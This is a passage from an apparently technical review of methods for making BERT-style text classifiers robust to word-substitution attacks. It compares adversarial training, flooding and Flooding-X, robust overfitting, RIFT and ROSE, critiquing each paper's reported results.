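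However, results from live attacks aren't consistent between papers. *Virtual Data Augmentation* (2021) also used BERT-ATTACK to test adversarial training, and often found that the training made BERT easier to fool. On IMDB, accuracy under attack was 31.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, 13.7% after FreeLB and 11.0% after a version of SMART without the limit on updates. Each method lowered accuracy under attack on four of six datasets. The IMDB results come from only 300 texts, but a drop of 17 points is much too large to be sampling error.

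Ordinary BERT's accuracy on IMDB under BERT-ATTACK was 5.8% in one paper and 31.0% in the other, which shows that the two papers set different limits on the attack. Their training settings probably differed too. FreeLB's benefit depends on details that a user might get wrong. Similarly, in the CreAT paper, changing FreeLB's step length raised accuracy on HellaSwag from 36.6% to 39.8%.

The gap between results on live attacks and on AdvGLUE has several possible causes. Only about half of AdvGLUE's test texts come from word-changing attacks, while the live tests used only those attacks. Li, Xu and colleagues also tuned FreeLB++ for two datasets, whereas Wang and colleagues tested ordinary FreeLB.

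A live attack can also fail because alterations that fool the model have become harder to find, even if they still exist. Adversarial training flattens the loss around each text, so the model's scores may give TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK less guidance. On IMDB, TextFooler needed an average of 488 queries per review against ordinary BERT and 1,026 against FreeLB++. Tests with a stronger search, or with texts altered to fool another model, would show how much of the improvement remains. Until someone runs them, the live results are good evidence that training on shifted embeddings hinders greedy attacks, but weaker evidence that it removes the underlying errors.

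### Training on real altered sentences

The alternative to perturbing embeddings is to run an attack on the training texts, add the altered sentences with their original labels, and retrain. Every example then consists of real word pieces. On AG News, this raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 19.1% to 38.6%, more than PGD or FreeLB did. On IMDB it did worse than either, and under BERT-ATTACK it raised accuracy by less than two points.

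Length is a likely reason, since IMDB reviews are nearly five times as long as AG News items and the number of possible alterations grows exponentially with length. A few altered copies therefore cover much less of what an attacker could do to a review. MixADA, a method that mixes pairs of examples to fill these gaps, did not help further on either dataset.

The method also requires the defender to know the attack in advance, while PGD and FreeLB need no synonym list. Li, Xu and colleagues tested how much this knowledge helps three other defences that rely on synonym lists. One of them, DNE, trains on points between a word's embedding and those of its synonyms. On AG News, its accuracy under TextFooler was 44.9% when it used the attacker's list and 28.7% when it used a different one. The other two lost 11 and 15 points when their lists differed from the attacker's. A high score for a defence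 trained on an attack's own substitutions may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy under other attacks.

Wrong labels are another danger. If TextFooler's "sappy motorbike" review is added to the training set with a positive label, the model learns to ignore a real change of meaning. Human checks would prevent this but are expensive for a large training set.

*Virtual Data Augmentation* tries to combine the two approaches. For each position in a text, a pre-trained language model estimates which words could appear there. The method adds random noise to these probabilities and uses them as weights to mix the words' embeddings. For example, the embedding for "good" might become mostly "good" with some "great" and "fine". The result still matches no single word, but it lies among the embeddings of plausible replacements rather than in whatever direction the gradient points.

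The method raised BERT's accuracy under BERT-ATTACK on five of six datasets, including from 32.7% to 45.0% on AG News, and left IMDB almost unchanged. The test favours the method, though, because BERT-ATTACK also takes its replacement words from a masked language model. Typos or a thesaurus-based attack would be a more independent check.

### What the training costs

An ordinary update takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, while FreeLB with K = 3 takes about three of each. Ordinary fine-tuning of BERT takes at most an hour, so tripling the time is practical for most tasks. FreeLB++ with 30 steps would extend an hour of fine-tuning to more than a day for each new task.

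Adversarial pre-training takes more computation at first, but the resulting model can then be fine-tuned normally. CreAT took 30 hours for BERT-base and 100 hours for DeBERTa-large, each on 16 GPUs. ALUM took ten days to pre-train BERT-base on 16 GPUs. A developer who has one task and knows the threat is word swaps is probably better off running FreeLB++ for a few dozen hours. CreAT's pre-training time would be hard to justify by its 1.6-point AdvGLUE gain on DeBERTa alone.

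Researchers still use the 2019 version of FreeLB as a baseline. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) runs it with three inner steps and a limit on perturbation size between 0.15 and 0.6, depending on the dataset, and describes these as the original settings. Li, Xu and colleagues give 0.01 as the usual limit, so part of FreeLB++'s advantage in their tests may come from an unusually weak FreeLB. On AG News, their accuracy under TextFooler was 30.5% with that limit and 45.8% with no limit, before they added any steps. Beating FreeLB with three steps and a small limit therefore doesn't show that a new defence beats the strongest form of adversarial training on embeddings.

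## Flooding and overfitting to adversarial examples

Flooding is a training rule that stops the loss from falling below a chosen level. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues designed it to improve accuracy on ordinary data (*Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, 2020). They argued that once a network classifies every training example correctly, lowering the training loss further makes it overconfident and worse on new data. If the same overfitting makes encoders easy to fool, flooding should protect them without training on adversarial examples. One team found that flooding protects BERT well, but another found no benefit.

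### The flooding rule

Flooding replaces the ordinary loss J on a batch with

J′ = |J − b| + b

where b is a small positive number called the flood level. If J is above b, J′ equals J and training lowers it as usual. If J is below b, J′ equals 2b − J, so the update that lowers J′ raises J. The training loss therefore hovers around b. In code, this takes one extra line.

Flooding doesn't necessarily stop a model from memorising its training labels. With b = 0.05, a model can reach the target loss by giving every correct label a probability of about 0.951, which means it classifies every training example correctly. When Ishida and colleagues chose b by accuracy on held-out data, the flooded models often still had no training errors.

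The rule also controls only the average loss. A batch of 32 has an average loss of 0.05 if one example has a loss of 1.6 and the other 31 have zero, so the model could be completely confident about those 31. The variant iFlood applies the level to each example separately. *Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding* (Holland and Nakatani, 2023) does the same but switches gradually between lowering and raising the loss. On unaltered data, this method was about as accurate as flooding and had a smaller gap between training and test loss.

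In experiments by Ishida and colleagues, flooding helped most when the training labels contained errors. On one artificial dataset with 10% of the labels flipped, it raised accuracy from 78.4% to 83.6%, while early stopping reached 81.1%. On standard image datasets, most gains were below one point. Unlike early stopping, flooding keeps changing the parameters after the loss reaches the flood level b. Ishida and colleagues describe this as a random walk and expect it to end in a flat minimum, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss.

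### One step down and one step up

The walk is not entirely random. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Flooding-X*, who applied flooding to BERT, explain its effect with two consecutive updates. Let g(θ) be the gradient of the loss at parameters θ, and let η be the step size. If the loss starts above b and the first step takes it below, training descends once and then ascends once:

θ₁ = θ₀ − ηg(θ₀)

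θ₂ = θ₁ + ηg(θ₁)

For a small step, g(θ₁) is approximately g(θ₀) − ηHg(θ₀), where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. Substituting this cancels the two large moves and leaves

θ₂ ≈ θ₀ − η²Hg(θ₀) = θ₀ − (η²/2)∇‖g(θ₀)‖²

because the gradient of ‖g‖² is 2Hg. The two updates together are therefore a single descent step on the squared length of the gradient, with a learning rate of η²/2.

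The loss J = aθ²/2 makes this easy to check. With a = 2, the loss is θ² and the gradient is 2θ. Start at θ = 1 with a step size of 0.1 and a flood level of 0.8:

- The loss is 1, which is above the flood level, so θ moves down by 0.1 × 2 to 0.8.
- The loss is now 0.64, which is below the flood level, so θ moves up by 0.1 × 1.6 to 0.96.

The formula gives the same result. The squared gradient is 4θ², its derivative at θ = 1 is 8, and 8 × 0.005 is 0.04. The squared gradient falls from 4 to 3.69.

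With one parameter this can't continue for long, since the loss determines the size of the gradient and flooding holds the loss near b. With many parameters, different settings can have the same loss, and some are flatter than others. In a quadratic loss, a descent step followed by an ascent step multiplies each parameter by 1 − η²a², where η is the step size and a is the curvature in that parameter's direction. At a step size of 0.1, a parameter with a = 2 shrinks by 4% and one with a = 1 by 1%, so the steep directions contribute a smaller and smaller share of the loss.

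*Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (2022) derives the same link without the approximation and tests it on an image model. With flooding, the gradient began to shrink around the tenth epoch, when the loss approached the flood level, and a larger learning rate led to a smaller final gradient, as the formula predicts. But ordinary training ended with a gradient close to zero at every learning rate, because the loss was almost zero. A small gradient therefore can't explain any advantage of a flooded model over an ordinary one, which would have to come from how the loss behaves further from the final weights.

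### What the argument assumes

The derivation uses the same gradient function for both steps, which is correct only if every step uses the whole training set. Fine-tuning uses a different batch each time. If the descent uses batch A and the ascent uses batch B, the total change is approximately

−η(g_A − g_B) − η²H_B g_A

The flattening effect comes from the second term, which scales with η². At a learning rate η of 0.00002, a common choice for BERT, η is 50,000 times as large as η², so even a modest difference between the two gradients can outweigh this term. These differences may not cancel over many steps, because they aren't random. Training descends on batches with a high loss and ascends on those with a low loss, so flooding also evens out the losses of easy and hard batches, which may matter more than the flattening.

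The argument also assumes that a model whose loss is flat around its parameters is robust to changes in its input. A link is plausible, because shifting a word's vector before it enters a layer has the same effect on that text as some change to the layer's weight matrix. But a change to the matrix applies to every text, while an attacker can choose a different shift for each. A model can therefore have a flat average loss and still be easy to fool on individual texts.

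For this link, Liu and colleagues cite work including *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021), which studies adversarially trained models. Flooding-X doesn't use adversarial training. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, gives another reason for caution. Adding the same numbers to every row of a classifier's matrix shifts all the scores equally, so the softmax probabilities stay the same, but it can make a common measure of last-layer flatness arbitrarily bad. In another example, a robustness guarantee based on that measure underestimated a rise in loss by a factor of more than 210.

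For more direct evidence, Liu and colleagues also added random noise to the embeddings of SST-2 reviews and found that the loss changed least in the Flooding-X model. However, encoders can withstand random changes much better than changes chosen by an attacker, so this test can't replace an adversarial attack.

### Choosing the flood level

Liu and colleagues found that a slight change in the flood level b could greatly change BERT's accuracy under attack. They designed Flooding-X to find a good level without trying many values. It compares gradients to identify when the model is about to overfit, then sets b to the training loss at that point.

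A small gradient step of size ε to lower the loss on one example changes the loss on another by about −ε g₁·g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the two examples' gradients. For instance, if three examples have gradients (1, 2), (2, 1) and (−2, 0.5), a step of size 0.1 on the first lowers the loss on the second by about 0.4 and raises the loss on the third by about 0.1.

Comparing the gradients of every pair of examples would take too long, so Flooding-X splits each batch by label and computes one gradient per group. For each pair of batches, it averages the cosine similarities between the gradients of groups with different labels, taking one group from each batch. It then averages these results over all pairs of batches in an epoch, or part of one, to get the gradient accordance.

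*Flooding-X* is inconsistent about what the sign of accordance means. Its definition treats a positive value as evidence that the batches are learning together and a negative value as evidence of overfitting. But the caption of its graph describes the model as overfitted when the value is above zero, and its discussion of the graph describes accordance changing from negative to positive just as test loss is about to rise. Both versions give the same flood level if the value crosses zero only once, but if it crosses more than once, a developer wouldn't know which crossing to use.

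A short calculation suggests that the inner product of the gradients for a positive and a negative review changes from negative to positive during training, at least for the classifier's weights in a task with two labels. The product is negative while the encoder gives the two reviews similar vectors, and it becomes positive once training has pushed those vectors in opposite directions. If so, the change of sign would show that the model has learned to separate the labels, which isn't the same as overfitting.

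### Flooding-X under attack

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on five datasets for ten epochs and attacked the model from the last epoch. In one of the datasets, MRPC, the task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. The table gives accuracy under the TextFooler attack. The plain flooding results use the best flood level found in a search with steps of 0.01.

| Dataset | Training examples | Ordinary | Plain flooding | Flooding-X | Best adversarial training |
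|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 10.8% | 26.4% | 34.9% | 19.6% (TAVAT) |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 24.5% | 39.5% | 40.5% | 29.5% (FreeLB) |
| AG News | 120,000 | 20.5% | 38.8% | 42.4% | 39.7% (TAVAT) |
| QNLI | 105,000 | 5.3% | 24.8% | 27.9% | 28.1% (PGD) |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 6.4% | 15.9% | 19.9% | 9.1% (InfoBERT) |

TAVAT (Li and Qiu, 2021) is another kind of adversarial training on embeddings. It stores a shift for each word in the vocabulary, so when "tedious" appears in a new review, the search starts from the shift that earlier reviews produced for that word. It also limits the size of each word's shift separately.

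Flooding-X also improved accuracy under BERT-ATTACK and TextBugger. On SST-2, accuracy rose from 8.8% to 27.7% under BERT-ATTACK and from 41.3% to 51.7% under TextBugger. Flooding-X beat all the adversarially trained models in 12 of the 15 pairings of three attacks with five datasets, without lowering clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues did not compare it with FreeLB++, the strongest embedding method in Li, Xu and colleagues' earlier tests.

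Flooding has the advantage of adding little training time. One epoch on SST-2 took 260 seconds with ordinary fine-tuning, 272 with plain flooding, 967 with TAVAT, 1,041 with FreeLB and 2,174 with InfoBERT. These times exclude the computation of the extra gradients that Flooding-X needs to choose its flood level. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* timed Flooding-X itself on RoBERTa-base and found that it took 1.1 to 1.3 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 2.2 to 3.1 times for FreeLB.

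### Whether less overfitting explains the gains

Even if these gains are real, they are weak evidence that memorising the training set makes BERT vulnerable. Liu and colleagues' results don't support their claim that flooding is more effective on smaller datasets, which they say a network can memorise more easily. MRPC is by far the smallest dataset and had the smallest gain from Flooding-X, 13.5 points. QNLI has 28 times as many examples and gained 22.6 points. It also had the largest relative gain, as its accuracy under attack rose to more than five times its original value.

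If the memorisation claim is right, accuracy under attack should also fall during ordinary fine-tuning as the training loss approaches zero. Liu and colleagues tracked both on SST-2 and describe no such fall. They report that by epoch 5 Flooding-X reached a relatively high accuracy under attack, about equal to that of ordinary fine-tuning in its last epoch, and that its accuracy rose steeply from epoch 7. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to have lacked this late improvement rather than lost robustness gained earlier.

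Most of the gain from flooding seems to have come after the training loss had moved up and down around the flood level for several epochs, so the movement itself may matter. This timing is also a problem for the idea that a low training loss causes the harm, because stopping ordinary fine-tuning early should then work about as well as flooding. Liu and colleagues did not compare Flooding-X with a model stopped at the same training loss, which would have tested this.

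### Attempts to repeat the result

Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, tried flooding alone on BERT-base with the same dataset and attack. Accuracy under TextFooler was 7.00% without flooding, 4.93% with a flood level of 0.0125, 7.49% with 0.025 and 4.13% with 0.05. The one apparent gain amounts to about four of the 872 reviews tested. Zhu and Rao conclude that flooding alone does not make a model more robust.

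Two later papers reran Flooding-X, and all four tests on SST-2 used BERT-base and TextFooler:

| Test | Training sentences | Epochs | Ordinary | With flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 67,000 | 10 | 10.8% | 26.4% plain, 34.9% Flooding-X |
| Zhu and Rao | about 60,600 | not stated | 7.00% | 4.13% to 7.49% plain |
| *GenFighter* | 6,920 | preset | 26.3% | 32.0% Flooding-X |
| *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* | 6,920 | 4 | 6.59% | 11.64% Flooding-X |

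*GenFighter* (2024), which introduces a different defence, tested flooding using published code with its preset values. Flooding raised BERT's accuracy under attack by 5.7 points on SST-2, far below the 24.1 originally reported, but from 8.8% to 31.9% on IMDB and from 46.7% to 56.1% on AG News. RoBERTa gained 13.4 points on IMDB, 2.1 on SST-2 and nothing on AG News.

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* says its poor results for Flooding-X agree with Zhu and Rao's. That is fair for RoBERTa and DeBERTa, whose accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 fell from 7.80% to 5.44% and from 8.57% to 7.36%. But BERT improved on all four classification datasets, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. The test also lasted only four epochs, so the training loss may hardly have reached the flood level. Most of the gain Liu and colleagues describe came after the seventh epoch.

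The two papers conflict most clearly on plain flooding, which reached 26.4% in Liu and colleagues' paper but never exceeded 7.49% in Zhu and Rao's. Zhu and Rao took their flood levels from the *Flooding-X* paper, so an unsuitable level is not an obvious explanation. However, they tried only three levels, while Liu and colleagues reported the result for the best level in a finer search. If Liu and colleagues picked that level by its result under attack, chance would have inflated the figure. The two teams also used different software to train the models, and Zhu and Rao ran each test only once. Several runs at each level, all for at least ten epochs, would show how much of the disagreement comes from chance.

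*Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* provides the best independent result for Flooding-X. It repeats Liu and colleagues' figures for TextFooler and two other attacks, but adds a test with a white-box attack that uses gradients to search over word probabilities. Flooding-X raised accuracy under this attack from 0.4% to 40.0% on IMDB, from 0.4% to 16.3% on AG News and from 16.3% to 47.8% on QNLI. These gains are therefore unlikely to come only from disrupting TextFooler's greedy search.

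### Confidence and misleading attack results

Differences in confidence could also distort these comparisons. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) found that a model can look robust because its probabilities are badly matched to its accuracy. If a model gives the correct label a probability of almost exactly 1 whichever word TextFooler deletes, the attack can't identify which words matter.

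An attacker can fix this by dividing all the scores by a constant, called a temperature, before applying the softmax, which doesn't change the predicted label. Scores of 30 and 0 give a probability of almost 1, but dividing them by 10 gives 0.953. Raina and colleagues urge researchers to include this check, but neither Liu and colleagues nor the later tests of Flooding-X report it. The correction could improve flooding's results relative to ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes probabilities closer to 1, so the uncorrected attack may overstate the ordinary model's robustness more than the flooded model's.

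*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* also tested label smoothing, which limits confidence on each example separately by setting the target probability below 1. On SST-2 under TextFooler, it raised accuracy from 6.59% to 12.25% for BERT, from 7.80% to 11.64% for RoBERTa and from 8.57% to 22.24% for DeBERTa. Flooding-X helped only BERT in that test. Limiting confidence on each example may work better than limiting it on average over a batch, but confirming this would require the same check with different temperatures.

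Training with a temperature of 10 had a much larger effect, raising BERT's accuracy under attack to 41.63%. To reach the same training loss, the model must produce scores ten times as large. If the attack then uses probabilities computed without dividing the scores by 10, they will be extreme, which is the situation Raina and colleagues warn about. They find that temperature scaling in training can improve genuine robustness, but this figure needs to be tested with rescaled scores.

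### Robust overfitting

Zhu and Rao mainly study overfitting during adversarial training. They trained BERT-base on SST-2 for 100 epochs with FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT, using ten inner steps to find each embedding perturbation. They then measured the loss on test texts whose embeddings they had perturbed with a ten-step PGD attack.

The loss on perturbed training texts fell to nearly zero within a few epochs, while the loss on perturbed test texts began rising early in training. This pattern, called robust overfitting, typically begins later in image models, when the learning rate drops. Zhu and Rao saw similar curves with BERT on AG News and with DeBERTa on both datasets.

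They then attacked the training texts again from new random starting points. The FreeLB and TAVAT models still had a low loss, so they hadn't just memorised one shift per text. But when the new attack took more than the ten steps used in training, loss rose sharply and accuracy fell. The models had learned to withstand shifts of roughly the size used in training, around the training texts.

*Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* suggests why models overfit to adversarial examples so easily. It compared the perturbations of the same IMDB review in successive epochs and found that 77% to 97% of their components had the same sign. Training on similar perturbations of a review in every epoch may lead a model to fit those perturbations instead of learning a more general defence.

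Some of the rise in loss on perturbed texts in Zhu and Rao's curves may be ordinary overfitting. Ordinary fine-tuning also raises the loss on unaltered held-out texts after a few epochs, and Zhu and Rao don't plot that loss for comparison. A rising loss also doesn't always mean more errors. In the *Fast Adversarial Training* experiments, accuracy under TextFooler fell slightly after 30 epochs only on IMDB, while it was still rising slowly on AG News and QNLI.

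### Dropout, weight decay and flooding

Zhu and Rao tried three ways of reducing robust overfitting. One was dropout, which switches off a share of the network during training. Rates from 0.1 to 0.4 did not help. Higher rates lowered the loss on perturbed test texts but also reduced accuracy, and below 0.7 the loss still rose with each epoch. At 0.7 and above, the loss fell during training, but only because the model had learned so little that its accuracy stayed low.

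Weight decay keeps the parameters small by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of their squares. Zhu and Rao tried strengths from 0.01 to 100. Small values made almost no difference and large ones reduced accuracy, while the loss on perturbed test texts kept rising.

Flooding worked much better. Here it applies to the loss on perturbed training texts, so it stops adversarial training from fitting them completely. With a flood level of 0.1, the loss on perturbed test texts stayed low for all three training methods, and accuracy on those texts improved. Among levels from 0 to 0.5, the loss was lowest at 0.2. At higher levels, the models stopped getting every training example right, which fits Zhu and Rao's view that memorisation causes robust overfitting.

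The results were mixed when they attacked the models with TextFooler, which changes the actual words:

| Training | BERT-base on SST-2 | With flooding | DeBERTa-v3-base on AG News | With flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.00% | – | 12.60% | – |
| FreeLB | 8.94% | 11.93% | 26.00% | 26.60% |
| TAVAT | 14.56% | 11.24% | 25.60% | 21.10% |
| InfoBERT | 6.31% | 6.77% | 27.50% | 29.50% |

Flooding improved FreeLB and InfoBERT but made TAVAT worse on both datasets. Across the six comparisons, it lowered scores by an average of 0.3 points. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could account for several of the differences. On SST-2, TAVAT without flooding was the best of the six adversarially trained models.

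Zhu and Rao acknowledge that protection against shifted embeddings may not carry over to changed words. During the first epochs of FreeLB training, BERT classified about 80% of the SST-2 test texts correctly under the PGD attack, compared with 8.94% under TextFooler. There is good evidence that robust overfitting occurs in encoders when embeddings are shifted, but largely removing it did little to improve accuracy under a text attack. It is therefore unlikely to be the main reason adversarial training protects encoders poorly against changed words.

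### No results on AdvGLUE

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhu and Rao tested their models on AdvGLUE, although its public development set includes SST-2 and QNLI. Their results don't allow a confident prediction of the models' accuracy on the benchmark. Flooding-X improved accuracy under three of AdvGLUE's word-changing attacks, but neither paper tested rewritten sentences, distractions or human-written examples.

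## Fine-tuning that limits changes to the pre-trained model

If fine-tuning makes encoders easier to fool by damaging what they learned in pre-training, limiting the damage should make them more robust. Some methods penalise changes to the parameters or to the model's output. Others freeze part of the network, for one update at a time or throughout training. A few of these methods help, but changing the model less doesn't seem to help by itself.

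### Distance from the pre-trained model

*How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) argues that adversarial fine-tuning causes more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. Altered texts are unlike the pre-training data, so the model's weights have to change more to fit them, and training usually takes several times as many steps.

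In one experiment, a pre-trained model was fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews. The loss was the usual cross-entropy plus a constant β times a penalty like SMART's, which measures how much the prediction changes when the text is altered. The distance between the current and pre-trained parameters, relative to the size of the parameters, kept growing throughout adversarial fine-tuning, even at a low learning rate of 0.00002. Raising β, which puts more weight on robustness, left the final model further from the pre-trained one.

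This shows that the parameters moved, but not that the model lost anything useful. Reordering a layer's attention heads, for example, would move many parameters without changing any output. Ebrahimi and colleagues even found that adversarial fine-tuning usually preserved BERT's grammatical abilities better than ordinary fine-tuning did. They shifted embeddings in any direction, while Dong and colleagues substituted synonyms, so the two kinds of training may have different effects. A better test is to prevent the forgetting and see whether the model becomes more robust.

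### How RIFT preserves old features

Dong and colleagues designed RIFT (robust informative fine-tuning) to do this. It keeps a frozen copy of the pre-trained model beside the one in training. Let Y be a text's label, T the frozen copy's vector for the text, and S the vector from the model in training. RIFT tries to maximise the mutual information between S and the other two together, which splits into two terms:

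I(S; Y, T) = I(S; Y) + I(S; T | Y)

The first term is high when S predicts the label, and minimising cross-entropy raises it. The second term is high when S contains a lot of information about T among texts with the same label. The model can therefore reorganise its features for the new task, as long as the new features keep the information in the old ones.

Without the condition on Y, the second term would reward spreading all reviews apart, but classification requires favourable reviews on one side and unfavourable ones on the other. With the condition, the model spreads reviews out only within each group. Removing the condition lowered BERT's accuracy under attack by 0.7 to 2.2 points.

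Mutual information is hard to compute for long vectors, so RIFT replaces the second term with a matching task. It takes N texts with the same label and alters each one. For each altered text, the model must pick out the frozen copy's vector for the original from among all N. The contrastive loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(f(s_i, t_i)) / Σ_j exp(f(s_i, t_j)) ]

Here s_i is the new model's vector for altered text i, and t_i is the frozen copy's vector for the original. To compute the score f, small trainable networks transform the two vectors, and the cosine similarity of the results is divided by 0.2. On average, log N − L is at most the mutual information, so lowering L raises this lower bound.

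For example, with four negative reviews, the vector for one altered review might have a similarity of 0.8 with its own original and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 with the other three originals. Dividing by 0.2 gives scores of 4, 1.5, 1.5 and 1, so the correct match gets a probability of 0.82 and the loss is 0.19. If all four similarities were equal, the probability would be 0.25 and the loss 1.39, which is log 4, so the bound would be zero.

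The frozen copy receives only original texts, because altered texts may be too unlike its training data for it to produce useful vectors. RIFT adds this loss, multiplied by a constant α, to the adversarial training loss.

### How much preventing forgetting adds

Dong and colleagues compared RIFT with the same adversarial training on its own, which trains the model on weighted mixtures of each word's synonyms. They also compared it with two simpler ways to prevent forgetting. One penalizes distance from the pre-trained parameters. The other, Mixout, resets each parameter to its pre-trained value at each step with a fixed probability, which they set to 0.6.

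The evaluation applied two synonym-swapping attacks to 1,000 IMDB reviews. The genetic attack keeps 60 altered copies of each review and improves them over up to 40 rounds. PWWS replaces words in an order that depends on their importance to the prediction.

| Training | BERT: genetic | BERT: PWWS | RoBERTa: genetic | RoBERTa: PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.1% | 40.7% | 42.1% | 45.6% |
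| Adversarial | 74.8% | 68.3% | 70.3% | 63.3% |
| Adversarial, distance penalty | 73.9% | 69.1% | 69.3% | 64.4% |
| Adversarial, Mixout | 75.4% | 68.8% | 70.6% | 63.9% |
| RIFT | 77.2% | 70.1% | 73.5% | 66.3% |

For BERT under the genetic attack, RIFT scores 39.1 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning. Adversarial training accounts for 36.7 of these points and the term that limits forgetting for 2.4. The paper's results for SNLI sentence pairs are similar. On average across both datasets, both models and both attacks, RIFT adds 2.0 points to adversarial training and Mixout adds 0.4, while the distance penalty lowers accuracy by 0.4. Preserving the information about the text in the model's output therefore works better than keeping its parameters close to their pre-trained values.

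The RIFT result uses the best of three values of α, but the other two still added 1.4 and 1.7 points for BERT under the genetic attack, so tuning α doesn't explain the whole gain.

Part of RIFT's gain in accuracy under attack comes from higher accuracy on ordinary text. On IMDB, RIFT raised adversarially trained RoBERTa's clean accuracy from 80.1% to 84.2%, a larger gain than under either attack. With and without RIFT, the model kept about 87% of its clean accuracy under the genetic attack, so RIFT made RoBERTa better at the task without making it harder to fool. For BERT, the paper gives the adversarial baseline's clean accuracy as 78.1% in one place and 74.6% in another. The lower figure is slightly below the model's accuracy under attack, which would be impossible on the same texts. If 78.1% is right, RIFT hardly changed BERT's clean accuracy, and its gain on BERT is in robustness.

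Every adversarially trained model was much less accurate than ordinary BERT on clean text. Ordinary BERT classified 93.1% of unaltered IMDB reviews correctly. RIFT classified 78.3% correctly, only 1.1 points more than under the genetic attack. Most of RIFT's errors under attack are therefore on reviews that it also misclassifies when they are unaltered.

Dong and colleagues also tried the term that discourages forgetting, without adversarial training. It raised RoBERTa's clean accuracy on IMDB by about 0.3 points, but they don't report accuracy under attack, which would have been the most direct evidence on whether forgetting makes ordinary fine-tuned models vulnerable to attack. The published results show only that preventing forgetting slightly improves adversarial training.

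### How ROSE selects parameters to update

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *ROSE*, freeze some parameters at each update instead of adding a penalty. They want to block updates that teach the model superficial patterns. Their first-order version uses dropout to find them:

1. It passes each text through the model twice with different dropout, so the two sets of probabilities differ slightly.
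2. It measures the difference with the same two-way distance that SMART uses.
3. It computes how strongly each parameter affects this difference. The size of the gradient is the parameter's sensitivity score.
4. It sorts the parameters by score and builds a mask, with 1 for the least sensitive share, such as 60%, and 0 for the rest.
5. It computes the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy loss and updates only the parameters with a 1. It uses the gradient from step 3 for nothing else.

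If the two passes give "negative" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the distance between them is 0.08. If five parameters have sensitivity scores of 0.02, 0.50, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.30, a threshold of 60% lets the three with the lowest scores change and freezes the other two.

ROSE builds a new mask at every step, so a parameter frozen at one step may change at the next. This limits each update but not the total distance from the pre-trained model, and Jiang and colleagues don't report that distance.

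The second-order version compares a parameter's current gradient g with m, a running average of its past gradients that the optimiser already keeps. The score is

r = | (1 − β₁)‖g‖/‖m‖ − 1 |

where β₁ sets how slowly the average changes and is usually 0.9. ROSE again updates the parameters with the lowest scores. The stated aim is to avoid aggressive updates, but the formula as printed does something else. A gradient of the same size as its average scores 0.9, while a gradient ten times as large scores 0 and counts as the most stable. Either the formula contains an error or this version works for a different reason from the one in the paper.

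The combined version averages the two masks. A parameter that passes both tests gets a full update, one that passes a single test gets half an update, and one that fails both stays fixed.

### ROSE's results on AdvGLUE

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, RTE, QNLI and QQP, leaving out MNLI, and tested it on the development sets of GLUE and AdvGLUE. The table shows accuracies averaged over the four tasks. Each underlying result is an average of five runs.

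| Training | Base: GLUE | Base: AdvGLUE | Large: GLUE | Large: AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.2 | 24.8 | 92.2 | 55.4 |
| Child-Tuning | 88.4 | 22.6 | 92.0 | 53.7 |
| R-Drop | 90.1 | 31.4 | 92.4 | 55.2 |
| SMART | 89.2 | 35.3 | 92.2 | 60.0 |
| FreeLB | 89.6 | 37.1 | 92.7 | 59.2 |
| ROSE, first-order | 88.7 | 40.4 | 91.4 | 63.2 |
| ROSE, second-order | 88.7 | 38.8 | 91.9 | 61.9 |
| ROSE, combined | 88.9 | 41.1 | 91.9 | 64.3 |

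Combined ROSE raised AdvGLUE accuracy by 16.3 points for RoBERTa-base and 8.8 points for RoBERTa-large, and lowered accuracy on ordinary text by less than half a point. The base model still scores below the 50% expected from guessing, since all four tasks have two labels. More than half of the large model's gain comes from QQP, where accuracy rose from 40.6% to 60.5%, while accuracy on QNLI rose by only 1.3 points.

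R-Drop and Child-Tuning each have one feature in common with ROSE. Like ROSE, R-Drop passes each text through the model twice, but it adds the difference between the two outputs to the loss and updates every parameter. It improved RoBERTa-base by 6.6 points but did not improve RoBERTa-large. Child-Tuning freezes some parameters, as ROSE does, but it updates the ones that carry the most information about the task, whether or not they are stable. It scored about two points below ordinary fine-tuning with both models, so freezing parameters alone doesn't necessarily make a model more robust.

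Jiang and colleagues also added ROSE's masks to R-Drop. This raised R-Drop's AdvGLUE accuracy to 38.8% for the base model and 59.6% for the large one, but ROSE alone scored higher at both sizes.

### The small test set and the choice of settings

The four development sets contain only 455 texts in total. Combined ROSE leads the best adversarial training method by about four points with each model, which is no more than the sampling error of a single score on so few texts. The paper's significance tests account for variation between training runs but not for the choice of texts. The evidence that ROSE beats ordinary fine-tuning is much stronger than the evidence that it beats FreeLB and SMART.

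The choice of settings further weakens the comparison. Jiang and colleagues searched ten learning rates and nine thresholds for ROSE, but they don't say which score they used to choose among them. If they used accuracy on the AdvGLUE development set, they tuned and tested on the same texts, and ROSE's scores are too high. For the other methods, they either ran a search or took the settings from published code, so some of those methods probably had less tuning.

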